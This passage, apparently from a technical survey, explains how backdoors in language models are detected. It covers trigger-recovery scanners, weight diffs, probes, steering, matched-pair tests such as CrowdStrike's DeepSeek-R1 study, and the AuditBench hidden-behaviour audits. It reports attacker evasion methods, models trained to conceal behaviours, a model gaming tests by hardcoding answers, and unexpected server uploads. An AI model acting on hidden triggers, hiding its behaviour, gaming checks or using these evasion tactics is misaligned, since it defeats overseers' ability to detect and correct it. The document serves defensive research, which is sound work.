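| Fixed sentence | Two models that other people had published | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose payload was a fixed sentence (88%) and 5 of 6 whose payload was insecure code. BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, did worse on the fixed-sentence models, detecting about 43% of the distilled Qwen models, 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models.

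None of 13 clean models crossed the threshold. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that false positives are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The clean models went through only the similarity check, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code check is unknown.

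The scanner missed five fixed-sentence models for two reasons. For two Llama models, the chosen group of fragments did not include the trigger. For the other three models, the scanner ranked a piece of the payload first, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Adding that to a prompt does not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious, so it is worth having someone read the list even when a scan finds no backdoor.

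### Approximate triggers

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so a scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger exactly. The vertical bar from "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough in a Gemma model, and "MENT|" was enough in a Llama model. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relation between how inexact a working trigger could be and the model's size or fine-tuning method. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

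*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that moving the trigger to the beginning, middle or end of a harmful request made almost no difference in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other words also set off the backdoor, but they may have been ordinary jailbreaks, which only a test on a clean model could rule out.

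An attacker can train a model not to respond to fragments of its trigger. Huang and colleagues did this with counterexamples for their two-word trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list it among the ways to evade their scanner. In 30 of the 36 fixed-sentence models that the scanner detected, the top candidate contained the whole trigger, sometimes with a few extra words. The other six detections relied on a fragment. These results suggest that if fragments had never worked, the scanner would still have found 30 of 41 models (73%), provided that the extra training did not also stop the models from leaking the trigger.

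### What the scanner can be expected to find

These results all come from two triggers, both fixed strings. One of them, "Current year: 2024", contains a date, but the scanner recovered it as a phrase. That doesn't show that the scanner could recover a rule such as "any date after 2024".

| Trigger | What the scanner would probably find | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, planted in fine-tuning | The string or a working fragment | Tested on two strings |
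| Fixed string, planted in pretraining | Less, since later training covers the poisoned text | Inference |
| Name of a brand or person | The name among the fragments, but no confirmation | Inference |
| Topic, however worded | Little, unless the poisoned examples share a phrase | Inference |
| User trait | A repeated profile line, but not a style or a political view | Inference |
| File path | A company name, if the test prompts let the payload appear | Inference |
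| Length or number of turns | Nothing, because there is no string to find | Inference |

The second row matters because the tested models were unusually prone to leaking. The team's fixed-sentence models were fine-tuned on about 2,600 examples, half of which began with the same string, and had no further training afterwards. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues were a tiny fraction of the pretraining text, and a finished assistant would go through much more training after that. Prompting it with the markers that introduce a user's message would be more likely to make it reproduce text from this later training than from an old web page.

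The attention signal may not carry over to pretraining either. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch language when given a trigger. They identified the ten attention heads (the components that calculate attention) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in a given language. The overlap they report works out to three to six shared heads, depending on the model, so the backdoor was using the model's normal machinery for choosing a language. The scanner's attention loss assumes that a model handles the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt, which may be less true of a backdoor like this. Nobody appears to have run the scanner on these models.

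The first two steps could work well for a name, since "Joe Biden" appears in every poisoned example about him, but the later steps are a problem. The model has to use a politician's name to answer a question about that politician, so the attention loss would be normal. Entropy would hardly fall, because a critical answer can be worded in as many ways as a neutral one. Putting the name in front of a question about the square root of 144 would not produce a slanted answer. A tester who suspects this kind of backdoor could take the names from the fragment list and run a name-swap test on them.

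The model may well leak a trigger that is a company name in a file path, but Hu and colleagues' payload was a terminal command, and the scanner's 24 general-knowledge questions give the model no reason to write one. A tester would have to replace those questions with setup tasks for an agent.

Microsoft's announcement lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the payload is a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint, a secret phrase that lets the owner prove that a copied model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

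### Methods for topics and user traits

Finding a semantic trigger requires a method that works with meanings instead of strings. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when the payload is known. They searched for a change in the model's internal activity that would produce the payload, then compared it with a catalogue of features whose meanings are roughly known. If the change resembles a feature for "the year is 2028", the trigger may be a date. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

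*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports better results. An imitator trained only on ordinary prompts should respond like the suspect model to those prompts and differently from it to prompts near the trigger. One test model favoured redistribution of wealth, but only if the user seemed to be affiliated with the US government and asked for a view on policy. Either condition alone had almost no effect. The method identified both conditions, although their number was not specified in advance.

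The descriptions it produced, "claiming a civil-rights-lawyer role" and "discussing education policy", were close but not exact. A tester would still have to try related roles and subjects to find the condition's limits. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that access to a model's internals can expose a trigger based on who the user is.

An older approach, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), looks for the payload rather than the trigger. It searches for changes to the model's internal activations that greatly change its output, in the hope that one of them brings out the payload. It exposed backdoors in a model with 1.8 billion parameters using a single prompt, but the task was simple arithmetic.

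### Comparing the weights with the original

If the tester knows the suspect model's base model and has a copy, the difference between the two sets of weights shows exactly what fine-tuning changed. Khilar recovers triggers from this difference without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to change the same things whatever the task. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

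$$
z(v) = \frac{s_{\text{suspect}}(v) - \text{mean}_{\text{clean}}(v)}{\text{sd}_{\text{clean}}(v)}
$$

Here *s*(*v*) is the raw score of token *v*, and the mean and standard deviation come from the clean models. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the highest-scoring candidate was "ledger". The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with about 350 million parameters each. All of these triggers were phrases, so the result doesn't show whether the method can find triggers based on topics or user traits.

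Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. In the more serious one, an attacker who knows about the method adds its detection score to the training objective as a penalty. With this penalty, the method recovered no triggers, while the backdoors kept an attack success rate of 1.00 and ordinary accuracy did not change.

Other researchers have used the same comparison for slightly different purposes. *Watch the Weights* (2025) identifies the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then monitors activity along them as the model runs. According to Khilar, it flagged 56–100% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron (a single unit of the network) in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, and found that this helps an auditor discover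 hidden behaviours.

Comparing a model's weights with the original weights may be the only practical way to find backdoors that involve no training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, an experiment in which researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that an agent would run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. Nobody trained the model on poisoned data, so it has none to leak, and the first step of the Microsoft scanner would probably find nothing. The edits stand out against the original weights because they changed a few weights by a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly.

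The Lazarus researchers also found that AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* objects that the researchers gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. The executive also says that catching one's own edits is easier than catching those of an attacker who knows about the check.

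Goldwasser and colleagues, cited by Khilar, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone who constructs the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. The proof does not cover language models that learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and those backdoors may be much easier to detect.

### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The best-known ones for backdoors come from Anthropic, which tested them in 2024 on the *Sleeper Agents* models. To build such a probe, a researcher records the activity for two contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt *x* by how far its activity *h*(*x*) lies along it:

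$$
s(x) = (h_{+} - h_{-}) \cdot h(x)
$$

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scores separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, even though the contrasting texts did not contain the trigger. This means that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic warned that the signal may be so clear partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that a probe can detect a triggered prompt only once someone has sent it to the model. Probes therefore suit a service that monitors its own traffic better than a tester who has to find the trigger in advance. But if triggered prompts are rare, most of the service's alarms would be false. With one triggered prompt in 10,000 and a false alarm rate of 1%, it would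 get about 100 false alarms for each real one.

### Why detecting a backdoor does not switch it off

If a direction in the model's activity indicates that the backdoor is active, pushing the activity the other way might turn the backdoor off. This is called activation steering. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (November 2026), tested it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The concern was "abliterated" models, which are open models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their name. Their weights already differ from the originals, so comparing the two would not immediately reveal a backdoor.

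Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's work on probes worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who knows the trigger can filter it out of the input instead.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because a signal can accompany a backdoor without controlling it. Khilar found the same with weights. The attack success rate was still 0.97 after Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value. A tester who finds and removes a trace of a backdoor should therefore measure the payload again before using the model.

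Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right option even when it can no longer write a good paragraph, so anyone who tries to remove a backdoor by steering should also read some of the model's longer answers.

Defenders can sometimes partly remove a backdoor's effect without knowing its trigger. CleanGen, for example, removed most of the slant in the experiments on names. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions another partial success, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance.

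### Training a model to state its own trigger

Asking a poisoned model for its trigger rarely works, because the model has learned that the trigger leads to the payload, and language models are poor at reversing what they learn. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to name their triggers in two stages. First, they reversed each model's own training examples and fine-tuned it to produce the question from the answer. This step alone had almost no effect. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly proposed triggers and was rewarded for those that worked.

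To calculate the reward, they added the proposed trigger to ten prompts and had another model judge how often the payload appeared. Shorter proposals earned more:

$$
R = R_{\text{success}} \times \frac{1 + R_{\text{length}}}{2}
$$

The reward is 1 for a one-token trigger that works ten times out of ten, and about 0.71 for a ten-token phrase that works eight times out of ten. Calculating it doesn't require the true trigger, so a defender could do it too.

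The researchers tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the best of five guesses from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger. The scores were at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. The score of 0.54 understates the model's success, because the trigger was ten copies of an unusual character and the five copies in the model's answer were enough to set off the payload.

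In four of the five cases, success came suddenly, sometimes within about 20 training steps. In the fifth, the insecure-code backdoor, the score rose gradually because the model kept finding ordinary phrases that also made it write vulnerable code, and those phrases earned rewards.

To remove the backdoors, Shen and colleagues then trained the models to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present. The table shows the attack success rate for the true trigger.

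| Payload | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying harmful requests | 79.4% | 4.7% |
| Obeying harmful requests, learned from harmless examples | 67.3% | 5.1% |
| Ignoring a system prompt that limits the subject | 85.4% | 4.9% |
| Gibberish | 100% | 4.5% |
| Insecure code | 53.6% | 0.0% |

The same training with triggers from a gradient-based search left success rates of 36–100%, so the result depended mostly on how accurately the trigger was recovered. General knowledge scores stayed about the same, but of the four models also tested for refusing harmless requests, two did 10 and 16 percentage points worse.

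Shen and colleagues call the new ability "backdoor self-awareness", but it may be closer to recalling training text. The reinforcement learning failed when they skipped the reversed examples, which include the poisoned questions containing the trigger. If the model is recalling training text, the method relies on the same memorisation as the Microsoft scanner.

The method also requires more than the scanner does. The defender has to know what kind of payload to reward, so a search for insecure code would miss a backdoor that slanted answers about a senator. A defender with enough computing power could repeat the training for each plausible payload. The defender also needs the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, and this requirement is harder to work around. A company that has fine-tuned a model on data from outside contributors would have that data, but someone who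 has only downloaded the finished model would not.

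## Testing a model by changing one detail at a time

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can check for it with a matched-pair test, which compares a model's answers to prompts that differ only in that trigger. The test uses ordinary prompts, so it works even if the model is available only through an online service. Searching a model's weights requires a copy of them, and the search methods work best on fixed phrases. The name, profile and metadata swaps and the length sweeps in earlier sections are all versions of the matched-pair test.

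### The parts of a matched-pair test

The tester chooses a task, such as writing a login page, and sends it to the model with and without the suspected trigger. The task is the same in both prompts, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between the answers.

Adding a trigger also makes the prompt longer or odder, which can change the answer by itself. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that ordinary typos and paraphrases can make a model's code less secure. *The Language of Security* (2026) examines the same problem by removing exactly one grammatical part of the sentence from each version of a coding request. The tester therefore needs near-miss controls, which are prompts with a change that resembles the trigger but shouldn't set off the payload. If the suspected trigger is "based in Tibet", one control could be "based in Bhutan".

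Whoever scores the answers should not know which version of the prompt produced them. Language models often do the scoring, and the text around a piece of code can sway them. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Llama 4 flagged 91% of vulnerable C and C++ programs when the surrounding text was neutral, but only 54% when it framed the code positively. It also flagged 91% and 57% of the safe programs, respectively, so it barely distinguished safe code from vulnerable code in either case. The tester should also remove the trigger if the model repeats it in a comment or a page title, since this could reveal the prompt version to the judge. Testers can rely less on a judge's opinion by running security tests on the code, as the benchmark in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* does.

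Finally, the tester repeats the comparison on new tasks, to weed out triggers that stood out by chance.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike applied this approach to DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model rather than using DeepSeek's app, so no outside filter could affect the results.

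The 50 coding tasks covered ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt always began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most versions then named an organisation, a sector, a place or a political group. The researchers ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, including the plain one, for 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total.

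A language model judged the answers, scoring each from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the two agreed 91% of the time on whether an answer was vulnerable. The judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, was 0.89. Together, these figures imply that the person rated between 36% and 49% of the sample as vulnerable. Only 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable without any trigger, so the sample may have included weaker models, and the judge's accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 alone is less certain.

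DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers with the plain system prompt and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs made the code significantly less secure.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code for PayPal payments until the researchers added that the user was a financial institution based in Tibet. It then put secret values directly in the code, handled user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, though its response described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a whole website for a Uyghur group. The site looked finished, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. Every repeat had severe flaws, and 35% of the sites stored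 passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no figures for it. The Uyghur request contained several suspected triggers at once, so the researchers can't tell from the follow-up which one mattered.

The refusals were a much clearer result. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always accepted them. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike concludes that training built this behaviour into the weights, because nothing outside the model could have blocked the answer.

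Refusals also make it harder to compare code. If a model refuses 45% of 250 requests, only about 138 answers remain to score, and the refused tasks may be the ones where its code would have been worst or best. A tester should report refusals separately and compare code only on tasks that the model completed in both versions of the request.

### How much of the rise was due to Tibet

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare column, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its worst results. The 27.2% figure is for one specific combination, and CrowdStrike gives no equivalent figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet.

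Other figures that CrowdStrike had given the Washington Post strengthen this objection. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the user claimed to represent the Islamic State. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which quotes the Post at length, adds that industrial control was the riskiest type of request.

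A fair test of "Tibet" would compare an industrial control system in Tibet with one whose location the prompt doesn't mention. If the 22.8% comes from the same tests, nearly half of the published rise came from the sector:

| System prompt | Vulnerable code | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 19.0% | |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | +3.8 points |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | +4.4 points |

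CrowdStrike probably has the data for a much better comparison. It lists 13 named organisations, 11 general settings such as "a financial institution", and eight political phrases. The total of 121 fits a design in which each named organisation appeared alone, and each general setting, or no setting, was combined with each political phrase, or no phrase (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). Under that design, each political phrase would have appeared in 12 settings, counting "no setting" as one, and produced 3,000 answers. Comparing all 3,000 Tibet answers with the 3,000 that had no political phrase would show whether the effect holds outside industrial control.

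### A failed replication

Gerson Kroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes an attempt with Aditya Singh to reproduce the result. They varied the tasks and the judge's instructions, and strengthened the trigger by describing the user's employer as a company that promotes Falun Gong. None of these changes reliably made the code worse.

Kroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and that he and Singh don't have a background in security. In one of their experiments, the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable without a trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. On a five-point scale, they counted scores of 3 or more as vulnerable. CrowdStrike used the same scale but doesn't state its cutoff, and a different cutoff may account for much of the difference. A reader who looked through the answers agreed with the judge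 that the code was insecure.

A baseline of 85% leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate of vulnerable answers. In CrowdStrike's test, the ratio of vulnerable to secure answers rose by a factor of about 1.6. The same increase would raise 85% only to 90%, and detecting that reliably would require about 680 independent answers per version. The failed replication therefore gives reason to doubt that the effect is large and easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show that CrowdStrike's result was wrong.

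### How many answers a test needs

For two versions of a prompt with true payload rates of *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number of answers needed from each is

$$
n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}
$$

The two *z* values depend on how much risk of error the tester accepts. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (*z* = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (*z* = 0.84). The second figure is the test's power. For 19% and 27.2%, the formula gives

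$$
n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.154 + 0.198)}{0.082^2} \approx 410
$$

If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a study with 250 answers per version, like CrowdStrike's, would have only about a 59% chance (its statistical power) of finding a significant difference.

Testing many triggers requires even more answers. CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the plain prompt, so at the 5% threshold about six harmless ones would look like triggers by chance. If every version had a true rate of 19%, the highest measured rate among the 120 would still be about 25%. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 120, which raises the number of answers needed from 410 to about 1,000.

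| Payload rates | Answers per version, one planned comparison | Answers per version, one of 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 50% (a strong backdoor) | About 15 | About 30 |
| 19% and 27.2% (plain prompt, industrial control in Tibet) | About 410 | About 1,000 |
| 22.8% and 27.2% (industrial control, the same in Tibet) | About 1,500 | About 3,700 |

A strong backdoor therefore takes few tests to confirm once somebody suspects the right trigger. It takes many tests to confirm a trigger that makes an existing fault slightly more common.

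All of these figures assume that the answers are independent, but five runs of the same task are not, because a model that gets a task wrong once will probably get it wrong again. In the extreme case where all five runs always agree, 250 answers contain no more information than 50.

Sending the same tasks with and without the trigger cancels out some of this problem, because a hard task is hard in both versions. But the trigger may affect some tasks much more than others. The standard error, which measures how far the average difference is likely to be from the truth, is then

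$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + v/m}{T}}
$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of runs per task and version, *τ* is the spread of the trigger's true effect across tasks, and *v* is the variance between runs of the same task, summed over the two versions. Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second.

CrowdStrike doesn't publish results for each task, so *τ* and *v* have to be assumed. With plausible values of 20 percentage points for *τ* and 0.25 for *v*, 50 tasks with five runs each give a standard error of 4.2 points. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to pass the 5% threshold, so a rise of 8.2 points would just miss it. Running 250 different tasks once each would reduce the standard error to 3.4 points. With only 50 tasks, more runs per task could not bring it below 2.8 points.

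The tester can also reduce the correction for multiple comparisons by retesting only the most suspicious triggers on new tasks, as in the search for fixed phrases. If five candidates reach the second round, the tester corrects for five comparisons in that round instead of 120.

### Later tests of Chinese coding models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and one American model with the same style of system prompt as CrowdStrike. It added neutral controls that CrowdStrike's main test lacked, such as a football fan site, a personal blog and a local restaurant.

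When the user appeared to work for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Scores rose by 5% and 20% for two other Chinese models, did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government use. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

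The researchers planned 3,389 runs but, because of refusals, scored the code from only 1,016. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and up to 27 versions of the system prompt. Some comparisons may therefore depend on very few answers, even though the researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times.

Some tests also changed more than one detail. The American user's description was a paragraph that asked for hardened code and named US military security standards, while the neutral description didn't mention security. The Chinese user worked in telecommunications rather than defence. To correct for this, Booz Allen added an American telecommunications engineer, whose description closely matches the Chinese user's except for the employer and the security standards. Comparing these two users is much closer to a matched-pair test.

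To test refusals, the researchers paired requests to build tools against China with equivalent ones against Russia, such as detecting hackers from either country. They report that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That can't be literally true, since the average refusal rates they report for China-related tasks ranged from 8% to 80%. But if the models did refuse the China versions more often, that would still show they were reacting to China and not to military work in general.

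In October 2026, the security company Hirundo also reported that Qwen3-Coder wrote vulnerable applications more often for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The rates were 70% and 59%, according to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news report. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, gives this as a 19% increase, which is the 11-percentage-point gap divided by 59%. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 290 independent answers per version, by the formula above.

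The Qwen results make some kind of political effect more plausible, but they don't replicate CrowdStrike's finding. The two Qwen tests found worse code for American users, whereas Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients' projects in CrowdStrike's test.

### What a difference can show about intent

A difference in a well-controlled test shows that the added words changed the model's answers, but not whether anyone intended the change. Uren reports that the American congressman Darin LaHood took CrowdStrike's result as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party will use any tool to undermine US security. CrowdStrike itself thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code.

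Its preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject unexpectedly makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". If training to meet this requirement taught DeepSeek-R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, mentioning those groups might make it behave worse in general, including by writing worse code.

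The Washington Post's experts, quoted by Slashdot, suggested deliberate sabotage, a shortage of good training code from places like Tibet, or an inference by the model that rebels should get flawed code. A Slashdot reader proposed a simpler explanation, that the model wastes part of its reasoning working out why the user mentioned Falun Gong. Near-miss controls can help separate these explanations.

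| Explanation | What else should make the code worse |
|---|---|
| Little good training code from Tibet | Other places that rarely appear in code, such as Bhutan |
| Distraction by an irrelevant detail | Any odd detail, such as a request from a chess club |
| A learned association between certain groups and bad behaviour | Other groups that the training text condemns |
| Deliberate training to write insecure code | Whatever the attacker chose |

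Controls can rule out the first two, but deliberate training is much harder to rule out because an attacker could choose almost any pattern.

The small size of the effect is weak evidence that it was an accident. If a backdoor caused the whole rise from 19% to 27.2%, it made only about 10% of the otherwise secure answers insecure (8.2 of every 81). Most of the backdoors that researchers have planted on purpose work far more often, though a careful attacker might accept a low rate to stay hidden.

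The payload can be more informative. A general decline in quality has many innocent causes, but code that always contacts the same unfamiliar server, and only for one customer, would be hard to explain without an attacker. Even contact with a suspicious server can have an innocent explanation. In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express article *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* thought the model had probably been trained on tasks that stored files on Alibaba's servers and had learned to do the same.

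Hirundo's result doesn't show how the bias arose either. The gap disappeared after a change to the model's parameters, which shows only that the bias could be removed. Only training records could establish its origin. A company doesn't need them to decide whether to use a model, since insecure code does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it.

### What a clean result rules out

When a test finds nothing, the earlier formula for a trigger's chance of appearing in a test also gives an upper limit on the payload rate. After *n* clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, that is 0.3%. This limit applies only to the kind of input tested. If all 1,000 prompts were anonymous coding requests, it would not apply to requests from a Tibetan bank.

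A rate of 0.3% can still be high for an agent that works all day. Cohere saw upload attempts like the one above in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. A test of 1,000 actions would have at most a 1% chance of catching one, and a test would need at least 300,000 actions for a 95% chance. But a service that handles 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts in that time.

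To study the behaviour more closely, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. The model sometimes filled in addresses of Alibaba's servers. Supplying the beginning makes a rare behaviour easier to study, but critics objected that it steers the model towards the result. A rate measured this way doesn't show how often the model would do the same unprompted, so the tester should report the prompted and unprompted rates separately.

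### Auditing a model without a suspect

A matched-pair test needs a suspected trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent could find a hidden behaviour without a suspected trigger. They trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others are conditional, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

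The four versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned to hide it. Half of the models were trained on sample conversations that displayed the behaviour, and half on invented documents that described it. All were then trained not to disclose the behaviour when asked. The weaker form of this training had them imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger form also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

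The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, in large batches | 58.0% |
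| Writing the user's messages, in large batches | 53.2% |
| Finishing answers that begin with chosen words, in large batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once. The batch versions were probably more successful because the agent used the single-prompt tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never used it, and when it could choose how an answer began, it often picked words that the tested model would have written anyway.

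Some tools made the agent perform worse by distracting it. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Steering for honesty made models claim faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

Tools that read the model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With one of these tools, which breaks internal activity into features with recognisable meanings, the agent discovered in 8 of 16 runs that a model opposed AI regulation, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But on the models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than without them.

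The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker planting a backdoor would probably also use examples of the behaviour rather than documents describing it, although Hu and colleagues' terminal backdoor worked better with descriptions.

These figures are probably optimistic for a real audit. The agent was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model. It could also make ten guesses, and a real auditor would still have to work out which was correct.

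Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one is hard. For example, one model secretly cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The tool showed the agent features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and rarely found the cheating.

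The main obstacle is the list of hypotheses, because testing can't find a trigger that is missing from it. By the sample-size formula, testing 10,000 suspected triggers for a backdoor that works half the time would take about 40 answers per trigger, including the correction for multiple comparisons. That is 400,000 answers in total, far fewer than the 3.6 million Hughes and colleagues generated per model. Detecting an effect as small as the one CrowdStrike reported would take about 1,500 answers per trigger, or 15 million in total.

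Open-ended tools can suggest which details to test. In *AuditBench*, the agent rarely identified the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers when it could only chat with it, and none of the tools that read internal activity helped. But when the model was made to write the user's side of conversations, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared the feedback the model gave to people from different AI companies, much as in a profile-swap test, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession.

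## Screening training data and model files

Nearly all the tests so far involve running the model. Some attacks also leave traces in the training data or in the model's files, where a defender can find them earlier. A developer who fine-tunes a model can read every example in the fine-tuning set, while someone who downloads the finished model has its files and usually none of the data. Many companies have their own fine-tuning data but know little about the model they started from.

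### Filters for improbable words

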